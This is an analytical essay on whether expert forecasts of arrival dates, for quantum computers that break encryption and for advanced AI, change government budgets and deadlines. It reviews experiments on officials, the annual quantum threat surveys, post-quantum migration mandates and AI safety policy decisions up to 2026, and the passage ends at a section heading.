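Suppose an official's best guess is that a technology will arrive in 30 years, with a standard deviation of 10 years, and an expert says 10 years. If the expert's standard deviation is 5 years, k, the weight on the expert's estimate, is 0.8 and the official should move to 14 years. If the expert's standard deviation is 20 years, k is 0.2 and the official should move only to 26 years. An official who ignores the width of the expert's range might move halfway, to 20 years, in both cases.

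Policymakers began with higher expectations of the programmes than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the evidence. Vivalt and Coville found statistically significant neglect of the range in only one of three regressions, though their estimates of its size differed clearly from zero in every group. They calculated that, after six new studies, a typical participant's 95% range would be 2.2 percentage points wide when it should be 3.2. People may neglect the range partly because they misunderstand confidence intervals. In a follow-up experiment, online workers offered to pay more for a study's results with a 99% interval than with the equivalent 95% interval, although the two contain the same information. Their valuations were somewhat more accurate when they saw sample sizes instead of intervals.

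Vivalt and Coville also asked 308 participants to divide a small fund between cash payments, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one randomly chosen person's division. Raising the reported benefit of cash payments by one percentage point increased their share of the fund by 7.1 points. Widening the confidence interval reduced their share by 8.4 points, and some of that money appears to have gone to research. By a rough calculation, the reduction would have been 14.5 points if participants had fully allowed for the wider interval, so they responded too weakly to the uncertainty.

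Officials who applied this habit to arrival dates could make a worse mistake. A wide range around a programme's benefit is a good reason to hold back money, but a wide range around an arrival date often means a higher chance of early arrival. Expert B had the same median as Expert A, for example, but B's timeline justified spending at once. An official who takes a wide range as a sign of weak evidence might spend less after seeing B's forecast than after seeing A's, although the calculation supports spending more. Nobody in the aid experiments had to judge a date, so it is not known whether officials would make this mistake.

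### Brazilian mayors and reminder letters

Hjort and colleagues ran two experiments through Brazil's national association of municipalities and followed officials long enough to see whether new information changed policy. In the first, 764 local officials estimated how much an early-childhood programme would raise children's cognitive skills, and most then learned the result of a real trial. Those who did moved their estimates a little over a third of the way towards the result on average, though about a quarter did not change theirs at all.

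The officials gave more weight to large studies, but not nearly enough. Under simple assumptions, they should have given a Colombian trial with 1,420 participants about eleven times the weight of a Jamaican trial with 130, relative to their existing beliefs, but they gave it 1.8 times the weight. Participants in the aid experiments similarly neglected ranges. Vivalt and Coville's participants also changed their estimates more after good news than after bad, but the Brazilian officials showed no clear sign of this, so it is unclear whether officials would accept a reassuringly late date for a dangerous technology more readily than an alarmingly early one.

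The second experiment concerned letters reminding people to pay their taxes. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited about half of the 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on trials showing that such letters work. Of those invited, 37.9% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal staff whether they were sending the letters. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points. If the invitation affected only the mayors who came, it raised adoption by about 3.8 points among all those invited.

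The experiment by Hjort and colleagues is good evidence that information can change what a government does. They acknowledge that a plain recommendation from the same trusted association might have worked as well without the research. They also note that the letters were cheap and simple, and that the result may not extend to harder policies.

Funding protection against an uncertain technology is a harder decision than sending reminder letters. The letters cost very little, and a mayor can expect extra revenue from them within the same term. Trials have already measured their benefit, and a mayor can stop sending them if they fail. An official who funds protection against a technology thirty years away pays now for a benefit that may never be needed, and no trial can show in advance that the protection will work. Mayors who could not stand again were as likely to adopt the letters as those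 who could, which suggests that hope of re-election was not the main motive, though mayors in their last term would still have had the extra revenue to spend.

The change in belief needed to prompt action also varies in size. When a measure costs almost nothing, an official who becomes slightly more convinced may well adopt it. But in the earlier example with a six-year lead time, the threshold for acting was about 6%. A briefing that raises the official's estimate from 1% to 4% changes their mind considerably but should leave the budget unchanged. Experimenters who observe only the budget would conclude that the official had ignored the forecast.

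### What local American officials supported

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Sophia Hatz and colleagues collected survey responses from 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The officials expected AI to bring more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, along with benefits such as innovation. Many felt poorly prepared to make decisions about AI. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, far more than sampling error would explain.

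The increase may be connected to AI researchers' estimates, which moved earlier by 13 years over roughly the same period. But ChatGPT also came out between the surveys, so officials may have changed their minds about regulation without hearing any forecast. The surveys can show that opinions on AI and on policy changed together, but not that one change caused the other. Support for the proposed policies was also strongly associated with party, with Democrats more in favour than Republicans, so some officials probably judged the policies by their general view of regulation.

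The surveys included one small experiment. Hatz and colleagues showed some officials a prompt about AI's long-term effects, then asked all the officials whether AI would be good or bad for the country between then and 2100. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports no statistically significant effect from the prompt. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing how officials react to the long-term future of AI, but it asked them only for an opinion and did not require them to spend money.

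### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which officials see different arrival dates or ranges for a dangerous technology and then decide how much to spend on safety. Existing methods would allow one. Each official could estimate the chance of arrival within ten years, read a forecast, estimate the chance again, and then divide a fund between a protective programme, a reserve for later use and ordinary public services. Asking for both a probability and a budget would show whether an official who spent nothing on protection had rejected the forecast or had accepted it and still preferred to wait.

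The forecasts could all have a median of 30 years and differ in the chance of early arrival. The briefings could also vary the programme's lead time. With the costs and harm from the earlier worked example, and protection that works, the best decisions would be:

| Chance of early arrival | Lead time of 2 years | Lead time of 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | wait | wait |
| 15% | wait | start now |

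Officials who look only at the median would allocate the same amount in all four cases. Those who react only to the chance of early arrival would spend more in both cases where it is 15%, including the one where a short lead time makes it safe to wait. Another group could read a forecast with a median of 15 years but the same 2% chance of early arrival. If that group spent more than the others with a 2% chance, the median would be influencing budgets when it should not.

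Experts disagree enough that the experimenters could use real forecasts instead of misleading anyone with invented ones. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which one quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematical problems) by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. Each official could read one of these forecasts, with a note that other experts disagree. To make the choice matter, the experimenters could carry out one official's allocation, as Vivalt and Coville did, in this case by giving the money to a real safety project.

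The main difficulty would be finding enough officials. In Vivalt and Coville's allocation task, about 300 people were enough to reliably detect a shift of roughly 5.5 points. Testing whether a forecast's effect depends on lead time would take about four times as many people for the same precision, or more than 1,200. Vivalt and Coville surveyed an average of 23 people per workshop, so reaching that number would take over 50 workshops. A national association like the one in Brazil could reach that many people at a single convention.

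Even a well-run experiment of this kind would leave out many influences on a real budget, such as ministers, lobbyists and competing departments. A field trial could include them by briefing randomly chosen public bodies on expert forecasts and checking their accounts one or two budgets later. The trial would need many bodies that face the same decision and have the authority to act on it, so most protection against advanced AI would be unsuitable as a subject. Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it would be a better subject, since thousands of public bodies have to decide when to start.

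## Quantum computers and the replacement of encryption

A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects bank transfers, medical records and government secrets. Nobody is publicly known to have built one. Experts have estimated when one will arrive in an annual survey since 2019, and several governments have set dates for replacing the vulnerable encryption, so changes in the estimates can be compared with changes in the plans.

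### How copied messages become readable

Public-key encryption lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, a common version, a computer publishes a huge number made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who found the primes could read the messages, but finding them would take an ordinary computer far too long.

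In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor worked out how a quantum computer could find the secret primes that some encryption depends on. He turned the search for the primes into a search for a repeating pattern, which a quantum computer can find quickly. The same approach breaks elliptic-curve encryption, which much of the internet uses. Specialists call a machine able to break these kinds of encryption a *cryptographically relevant quantum computer*. Quantum computers use *qubits*, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Such a machine is hard to build because slight disturbances can spoil a qubit, so engineers have to combine many unreliable physical qubits into each reliable "logical" one.

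*Post-quantum migration* means replacing the vulnerable methods with new ones that run on ordinary computers and that cryptographers believe a quantum computer couldn't break. Organisations can't safely wait until a quantum computer can break the old methods, because a spy can copy encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. The deadline is later for digital signatures, which computers use to check that a website or software update is genuine. A forger needs a working machine at the time of the forgery, so the new signatures only need to be ready before such a machine exists.

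### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple test for when to start. As Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, explain it, an organisation needs to know how many years its data must stay secret (x), how many years its migration will take (y) and how many years remain until an attacker has the machine (z). Protection comes too late for some of the data if

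x + y > z.

Suppose a health service must keep records secret for 10 years, needs 7 years to migrate to new encryption, and expects a quantum computer to be able to break its current encryption 12 years from now. Records sent before year 2 will no longer be sensitive by then, and records sent after year 7 will use the new encryption, but those sent in the five years between will be exposed. Each year the service delays starting the migration exposes another year of records.

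In the earlier example, an official whose programme took only two years could safely wait for news, but the health service may not be able to. If its records had to stay secret for 15 years, even an overnight migration would come three years too late to protect some of them.

Nobody knows when a quantum computer able to break current encryption will arrive, so it makes more sense to use a probability. If F(t) is the chance that it arrives within t years, the chance that the migration to new encryption is too late for some data is F(x + y), where x is the number of years the data must stay secret and y is the number of years the migration takes. In the latest annual survey, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, the experts' average estimate of the chance of arrival was 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen.

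| What needs protection | Years it must stay secret | Years until migration is complete | Chance of being too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 5 | 5 | 28–49% |
| Messages | 5 | 10 | 51–70% |
| Messages | 10 | 5 | 51–70% |
| Signatures | 0 | 10 | 28–49% |

An organisation that finishes migrating five years later therefore raises its risk from the figure in the first row to that in the second. One that will accept only a 5% risk must keep x + y below the time when F reaches 5%. In the raw counts from the 2024 survey, F is just above 5% at five years even on the lowest reading of the answers. Few large organisations could migrate within five years, so few could meet this limit even if their data needed no secrecy afterwards.

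These are the chances that somebody could read the data. For harm to follow, an attacker must also have copied the messages and think them worth decrypting. A machine that needed a day to break each key could break only about 365 keys a year, so its first owners would probably target military secrets or the keys that protect whole networks rather than ordinary people's shopping. A hospital and an intelligence agency with the same x and y may reasonably feel different degrees of urgency.

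### The annual survey

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that works with the financial industry, publishes the survey with evolutionQ, a security company that Mosca co-founded and runs. Each year, the researchers ask invited experts how likely it is that somebody will build a quantum computer that can factor a 2048-bit number in under 24 hours, which would break RSA-2048, a standard form of RSA. The experts estimate the likelihood of this happening within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years.

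They choose from seven bands instead of giving a number. To get the low end of the published range, Mosca and Piani count each answer as the lowest probability in its band and average the results. To get the high end, they use the highest. These were the answers for ten years in 2024:

| Answer | Experts | Counted as, low end | Counted as, high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 4 | 0% | 1% |
| Below 5% | 11 | 1% | 5% |
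| Below 30% | 7 | 5% | 30% |
| About 50% | 5 | 30% | 70% |
| Above 70% | 3 | 70% | 95% |
| Above 95% | 2 | 95% | 99% |
| Average of all 32 | | 19% | 34% |

The 19–34% range reflects only the width of the bands, so it is not a margin of error. The experts disagreed by far more than that. Nearly half of them put the chance below 5%, while the five most confident accounted for two-thirds of the low-end average. One respondent called the odds of breaking RSA within ten years "near-zero", but added that progress might suddenly speed up.

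The high-end estimate for ten years has risen in each of the last three editions of the Global Risk Institute's Quantum Threat Timeline Report, while the number of experts has fallen. The *2021 Quantum Threat Timeline Report* drew on nearly fifty experts. *Predicting 2037*, a post on a consultant's website, gives 40 for 2022. The later numbers come from the reports themselves, including Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*.

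| Edition | Experts | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | up to 27% |
| 2023 | 37 | up to 31% |
| 2024 | 32 | 19–34% |
| 2025, published March 2026 | 26 | 28–49% |

Some of the jump in the last edition comes from the passing of time, because a ten-year forecast made a year later ends a year later. In the 2024 survey, the high-end average rose from 34% at ten years to 62% at fifteen, or between five and six points a year. If the experts' expectations for each calendar year had not changed, the next survey's high-end average at ten years would have been about 40%.

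A change in who replied could explain more of the rise. If six of the 2024 experts who answered "below 5%" had dropped out, the high end would have risen from 34% to 41% without anybody changing their mind. Ivezic (2026), in a review also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, makes a similar criticism and points out that none of the 26 experts was based in China. Mosca and Piani themselves warn readers about small samples. They also track 14 people who answered every survey from 2019 to 2024, and that group's estimates for a given calendar year were more consistent than the whole panel's.

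According to Ivezic, experts surveyed from 2019 to 2021 gave a higher chance of quantum computers breaking encryption by the mid-2030s than those surveyed in the next two years. Mosca and Piani attribute the dip to the pandemic, when investors became more cautious and some research stopped. If they are right, the latest estimates are partly a return to the earlier view.

EvolutionQ sells products and services for the migration, as Mosca and Piani declare in their report, so the company stands to gain if readers think the threat is close. Many of the experts also have an interest, because they build quantum computers and need continued funding. These interests don't show that the estimates are too early. The researchers have kept the main question the same and publish the raw counts, so anyone can recalculate the averages.

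Other sources give different estimates. In January 2025 Kaveh Bashiri, an author of a study for Germany's cybersecurity agency, wrote in the mailing-list thread *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"* (2025) that the team thought the machine would exist within 16 years "with high probability". The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein replied that the study should make this clearer. Defenders who rely on a builder's conservative forecast are being optimistic about how long they have to prepare.

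Riedel (2020) posted a model that extrapolated past growth in quantum hardware. One commenter concluded from it that the chance of an attack on RSA-2048 by 2040 was about 10% at most, and asked whether the experts were too optimistic about the technology. Mosca's record is hard to judge so far. In 2015 he gave a one-in-seven chance that somebody would break RSA-2048 by 2026 and even odds by 2031. If 2026 ends with no known machine that can break it, that would be consistent with both his forecast and a forecast of one in a hundred.

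### The shrinking machine

The date when quantum computers can break encryption depends on how large a machine an attacker needs as well as on how fast hardware improves, and theorists keep reducing the size needed. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2048-bit number would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to under a million qubits. The smaller machine would take up to a week, so it would not pass the survey's 24-hour test, but a spy with a valuable target could accept the wait.

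The estimates fell again in early 2026. Ivezic reports that the Pinnacle Architecture would need fewer than 100,000 physical qubits, under aggressive assumptions. The estimated number of qubits therefore fell by a factor of about 200 from 2019 to 2026. These are calculations, and nobody has built even the smallest of these machines. Each estimate also depends on how reliable the designers assume the qubits will be, so comparing the totals alone makes the progress look more certain than it is.

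Elliptic-curve encryption may be broken before RSA. Ivezic reports that Google's researchers estimate that breaking it would take roughly half as many qubits. Shaw, an analyst at a quantum research firm, argues that the field's long concentration on RSA-2048 now looks "materially misguided", because recent work makes elliptic-curve encryption vulnerable much sooner. The annual survey covers only RSA, so an official who relies on it may have a careful estimate of the wrong event. Surveys about AI have the same problem when they cover only AI that can do every task, but a narrower ability would cause the harm.

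Several of the 2026 results appeared after the experts had answered the latest survey, so the 28–49% doesn't reflect them. Ivezic would rather track measurable progress, such as the number of logical qubits and how long they can run. He publishes such a benchmark, so he has a product to promote, but his criticism of annual surveys is fair. Still, to predict when anybody will have the 100,000 good qubits an attacker needs, officials must judge how fast engineers will make progress and how much governments will spend, including in secret. Of the 22 experts who commented on secret research in the latest survey, most thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more.

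### Deadlines and costs

Governments began planning before the survey existed. The US National Security Agency (NSA) announced in 2015 that it would move to quantum-resistant methods, and in 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to submit candidate methods. NIST published the first three finished standards in August 2024. *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026*, a guide on Ivezic's website, lists the main American dates before 2026.

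| Who set the date | When | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| White House | May 2022 | Remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035 |
| NSA, for national security systems | September 2022 | Only new methods by 2030 for software signing and network equipment, by 2033 for most other products |
| NIST, in draft | November 2024 | Discourage the old methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035 |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | March 2025 | High-risk systems by around 2030, everything by 2035 |
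| European Union | 2025 | Critical infrastructure by the end of 2030 |
| Google | early 2026 | Its own migration by 2029 |
| White House | June 2026 | Most important civilian systems by the end of 2030 for keys and 2031 for signatures |

The British dates come from a summary by IBM, which sells quantum computers and migration services. A journalist notes in Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* that the new American date closely matches the European one.

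President Trump set the June dates in an executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026). He also gave procurement officials 180 days to propose a rule requiring many federal contractors to comply by the end of 2030. The order offers owners of power grids and other critical infrastructure help with their plans but sets no deadline for them. Carrying out the order depends on funding from Congress.

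Two days later, the White House budget director set out the details in a memo, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). Agencies should spend 2026 and 2027 finding their vulnerable systems and planning, then run pilots, and then replace the most important systems. The deadline for the remaining civilian systems is still 2035. The memo puts key agreement before signatures, which makes sense if the main danger is spies copying messages today to decrypt later.

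Google has chosen the opposite priority, putting signatures and other proofs of identity first. Its *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* attributes the 2029 date to progress in hardware, error correction and estimates of the machine's size. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, infers from Google's priority that the company fears a working machine as early as 2030. This is reasonable, because signatures become urgent only when the machine is close. Cloudflare also reports that an IBM security executive couldn't rule out attacks on high-value targets as early as 2029.

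Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer at the US Department of Energy, called the government's 2031 deadline "too late. Way too late" because adversaries are already copying data, according to FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. By Mosca's inequality, she is right about any secret that must be kept for decades. But no deadline can protect messages already copied, so the value of an earlier date depends on how much more data it would protect and what it would cost.

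In July 2024 the White House estimated that migrating the government's priority systems between 2025 and 2035 would cost about $7.1 billion, excluding national security systems. The estimate assumed the slower schedule. A faster one may cost more, because agencies save money by changing the encryption when they replace old equipment, which Vought tells them to do where they can. Agencies must include an estimate of resources in their new plans.

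Some of the lead time is outside an agency's control. Encryption products must pass NIST validation before agencies can use them, and *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026* puts the wait at around 18 months or longer. Trump ordered NIST to speed up validation. Guidance has also arrived late. Agencies' plans were due around 22 October 2026, but the press reported NIST's migration roadmap only on 27 October, in Dille's *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards* (2026). Two days later, Coker's *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (2026) described the roadmap as a way for agencies to decide which sensitive systems to move first, a choice their plans should already have contained.

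Moving too early is also risky. In 2022, two researchers at a Belgian university broke SIKE, one of NIST's remaining candidates, in 62 minutes without a quantum computer. An organisation that had already built its systems around SIKE would have had to start again. This resembles the earlier example in which early protection fails half the time. Organisations can reduce the risk by using an old method and a new one together, so that an attacker has to break both, or by designing systems so that the method is easy to change. Vought warns that the combined approach is complicated and expensive to run, and treats it as temporary.

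### What browsers and companies have done

Much of the web's migration happened quickly. In March 2024, fewer than 2% of the secure connections that Cloudflare measured used post-quantum key agreement. Google turned it on by default in desktop Chrome the following month. By late October 2025, more than half of the human traffic to Cloudflare's network used it. The two measurements don't cover exactly the same connections, but that difference can't explain such a large increase.

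Very few of the people who made those connections had chosen to use the new encryption. Their browser updated itself, and the company at the other end had already updated its servers. The new encryption protects a message between a browser and Cloudflare's network, but not necessarily on the rest of its route or inside a company's own systems. It also doesn't protect digital signatures, almost none of which had been replaced by then. Measured web traffic therefore makes the world look much better prepared than it is.

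In a poll published in April 2025 by ISACA, an association of security and audit professionals, 62% of respondents worried that quantum computers would break today's internet encryption, but only 5% said their organisation had a defined strategy for quantum computing. IBM expects that a quantum computer able to break this encryption may arrive five to six years before most organisations finish migrating to encryption that can resist it. IBM has a commercial interest in this forecast, but the forecast is consistent with the poll.

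Lack of awareness doesn't seem to be the main reason for delay, at least in finance. For the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline 2025*, evolutionQ interviewed executives, mostly from financial institutions. All knew about the threat, and most knew about the new standards. They said their organisations' leaders could now discuss the threat, which had not been true a year earlier. They agreed that a clear directive from regulators would make financial institutions act immediately, but their guesses at when regulators would act ranged from one to five years.

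An executive may have good reasons to wait for a directive. A bank that moves first pays to test new products, and its systems must still work with those of banks that haven't moved. If it waits, it can buy what everybody else is buying, and no shareholder will ask why it spent the money before its competitors did. The interviews can't show whether the executives would act as fast as they claimed. People who agree to discuss the quantum threat with a security company are also probably better informed than most.

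### Estimates, standards or orders

Experts' estimates changed little between 2022 and 2024, when the high-end estimate of the chance that a quantum computer could break current encryption within ten years rose from 27% to 34%. Several companies nevertheless made large changes in that period. The messaging service Signal added post-quantum protection in September 2023, Apple announced it for iMessage in February 2024, and Chrome followed in April. All three moved before NIST had finished its standards, and no law required them to. Signal and Apple controlled the software at both ends of a conversation, and Google controlled enough of it to make a difference, so each could protect millions of people with an update. They acted because such a computer was possible, and a change of a few points in a survey probably would not have altered their decisions.

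For governments, the finished standards probably mattered more than the survey. FedScoop's reporter describes the June 2026 dates as a recalibration, since officials had chosen 2035 before any replacement encryption had been approved. The NSA had already used 2030 in 2022, and NIST had used it in 2024, before Gidney's estimate of a smaller machine and the jump in the survey. In June 2026, Trump ordered more of the government to meet that date.

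In one of the June documents, Vought writes that steady progress may produce such a machine "in the coming decade", so the guide on Ivezic's website isn't quite right that none of them estimates when it will exist. But Vought doesn't derive a deadline from that phrase, which would fit 2028 as well as 2033. Expert estimates may still have affected when Trump signed the order, which came three months after the latest survey and soon after Google's announcement. Historians would need drafts and letters from before March 2026 to establish whether they did.

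Google's 2029 date is the best evidence that an estimate changed a plan. At the time, its staff cited lower estimates of the machine size needed as a reason, and EFF's *Yikes, Encryption's Y2K Moment is Coming Years Early* (2026), a post by a digital-rights group, attributes the change to two new papers. Google also changed what it would do first, consistent with expecting an earlier machine. The estimates that seem to have influenced it were engineers' calculations of what an attacker would need, some by its own engineers. Google sells cloud services and builds quantum computers, so an early date may help its business, but it has also committed to doing the work.

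Banks have been slower to act, although their executives believe the threat is real. The experiments on officials found the same gap between belief and action. The executives' accounts suggest that forecasting an even earlier arrival would not move banks much without an order from a regulator, so persuading regulators may be more useful than persuading banks.

It will remain unclear for years whether the estimates are right, and the move to new encryption may make them harder to check. Klaus Mølmer, a physicist who answered the 2024 survey, pointed out that once most of the world has replaced its encryption, sponsors will have much less reason to pay for a machine that breaks the old kind. If no such machine exists in 2040, the experts may have been wrong, or governments may have lost interest in building one because the forecasts had led people to replace their encryption.

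The effect of legal deadlines should be easier to observe. The proposed rule for contractors is due in December 2026. If officials adopt it, researchers could check whether companies that sell to the government migrate faster than similar companies that don't. Both groups will have heard the same forecasts and can use the same standards, so a large difference in speed would be good evidence that the rule caused it.

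## How governments have used AI timelines

Several governments have set dates for replacing encryption, but none appears to have set a date by which protection against advanced AI must be ready. Officials have nonetheless cited estimates of when advanced AI will arrive in arguments about budgets and rules. Such an estimate probably influenced a decision if the official heard it beforehand and would have decided differently given a very different estimate.

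### Von der Leyen's "next year"

On 20 May 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2025) told the Annual EU Budget Conference that when officials negotiated the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

She was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU had committed 90% of its current budget from the start, and the flexible part was worth less than 4%. Her next example of something nobody could plan for was natural disasters. She proposed no money for AI safety, and mentioned AI again only as one of the industries that a new competitiveness fund would invest in.

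"Around 2050" was a fair summary of what surveys of AI researchers had found, but "next year" was about two decades earlier than the latest survey's median. On 10 November 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter from 73 scientists who objected to the claim (MLex, 2025, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*). They wrote that the Commission had disclosed its sources only after a lengthy process. According to the letter, von der Leyen had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, which the signatories called marketing (reproduced in peberanek, 2025, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*).

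All three executives run companies that gain when people expect rapid progress. That was a good reason to check their claims against other forecasts, though it doesn't make the claims wrong. The claims are also hard to verify because there is no agreed test for "approaching" human reasoning.

A Commission spokesperson replied that it was not predicting human-level AI next year, only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The spokesperson said planning should not be tied to forecasts made five or ten years earlier. The Commission could drop the date without weakening its argument, because a shift in expert estimates from 2050 to 2035, or even to 2090, would still have been a reason not to fix nearly all spending years ahead.

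In July the Commission proposed a budget of about €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034. Von der Leyen's *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget* calls it more flexible. The war in Ukraine gave her a more concrete reason for flexibility than AI did. Euronews (2025) reports that she wanted to enlarge a €50 billion aid scheme for Ukraine that had kept individual member states from vetoing payments.

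Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that predictions of AGI have influenced EU policy well beyond one speech. They point to the Commission's AI Continent plan, which predicts that the next generation of models will bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also cite a €7 million project to give Commission staff a generative AI tool, nearly €200 million in cloud contracts and a goal of tripling Europe's data centre capacity. The cloud payments date from 2020 to 2024, so the speech can't have caused them, and a government might want more data centres to catch up with the United States. Even if the critics are right, the forecasts led the EU to spend more on building and using AI, not on safety.

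### "Proven wrong" in 2025

Three months after the speech, American officials made the opposite claim about timing. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which reprints the opening of an MIT Technology Review article, quotes two White House advisers who saw the disappointment as vindication. David Sacks, then responsible for AI policy, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "now effectively proven wrong". Sacks also thought fears of job losses were overblown, according to Fortune (2025).

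Some forecasters had moved their dates back. Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* reports that Krishnan was annoyed when Daniel Kokotajlo revised the forecast behind *AI 2027* to about 2030. But nobody could prove in 2025 that a forecast for 2027 was wrong, and a three-year delay does not make preparation pointless.

The 20 safety researchers and advocates interviewed for the MIT Technology Review article did not think the slower progress undermined their case, though most said their timelines had lengthened slightly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern had never depended on AGI being imminent. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that many people should be working on the problem if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years. Her argument is reasonable when preparation takes a long time, but it doesn't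 determine how much a government should spend. *The Perception Gap* warns that disappointing releases may give officials such as Sacks a false sense of security.

The Trump administration turned away from AI safety rules before GPT-5 came out, so disappointment with the model cannot explain the change. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI testing on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. In June, the commerce secretary renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that officials had used national security as a pretext for regulation. When GPT-5 came out, Sacks and Krishnan used it to defend this existing policy.

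Vance also knew about at least one short timeline, *AI 2027*, which Marcus notes he had mentioned publicly. It had no visible effect on the administration's policy. GPT-5 may have made officials slower to change course later, but only internal papers could show whether it did.

### Safety bodies since 2023

The table lists government decisions alongside the latest published survey of AI researchers. The last column shows the year by which the researchers thought there was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence.

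| When | Decision | Survey date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Britain announces £100 million for an AI taskforce | 2060 |
| November 2023 | Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes | 2060 |
| January 2024 | European Commission creates its AI Office | 2047 |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order on testing | 2047 |
| June 2025 | The US institute becomes CAISI | 2047 |
| June 2026 | Trump asks companies to let the government review new models | 2047 |
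| September 2026 | Six companies sign a voluntary safety accord | 2042 |

British ministers committed their first large sum when the survey's estimated arrival date was 2060, and Trump ended the American testing requirements after the estimate had moved 13 years earlier. The survey therefore doesn't explain either decision. Britain acted about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, when prominent researchers were publicly calling for a pause. American policy changed when a new president took office. Officials may have been following other forecasts, as von der Leyen did, but the timing of their decisions isn't evidence that they were.

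In 2024 Congress allowed the American AI safety institute up to $10 million, less than a tenth of what Britain had announced for its taskforce, although officials in both countries could read the same forecasts. The gap in safety investment was smaller than these figures suggest, because ministers also wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and adopt AI. Britain said it would maintain the yearly funding for the rest of the decade if the need continued. In February 2025 it renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute to emphasise crime and national security. The European Commission planned more than 140 staff for the AI Office, but only one of the office's five units was for AI safety.

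Rules written in this period mostly avoided dates. Biden's order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Officials can apply such rules without knowing when AGI will arrive. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and engineers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount.

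The renamed American institute kept testing models. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to check new models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). This was valuable in 2026, when an administration that had mocked the reasons for creating the institute needed somebody to examine a dangerous model. If Trump had closed the institute, officials would first have had to recruit specialists and persuade companies to trust the government with unreleased systems.

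### Claude Mythos and the June 2026 order

Anthropic's Claude Mythos was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws that the government considered it a security risk. The White House opposed the company's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The National Security Agency began using the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft products. Officials who had dismissed safety testing were soon discussing a formal review of new models before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to theirs.

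CIO Dive also links the resulting executive order to worries about Mythos. Sarma and colleagues had observed a few months earlier that no single AI milestone had changed policy dramatically. Mythos looks like an exception, perhaps because officials could see what it might do to a power company or a hospital without needing a forecast of AGI.

Industry had more influence on what the order contained. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks, who had left his post by then, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump cited America's lead over China (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*). The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's review time from up to 90 days to 30 (Michigan Public,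 2026, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*), and companies could decline to take part.

Policy analysts disagreed about the order. Dean Ball, quoted in Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, thought it was a mistake and a surprising win for the administration's safety camp. Dave Kasten called 30 days a reasonable compromise but pointed out that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew. A review before public release does not protect against anything that goes wrong during that month.

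### The September accord

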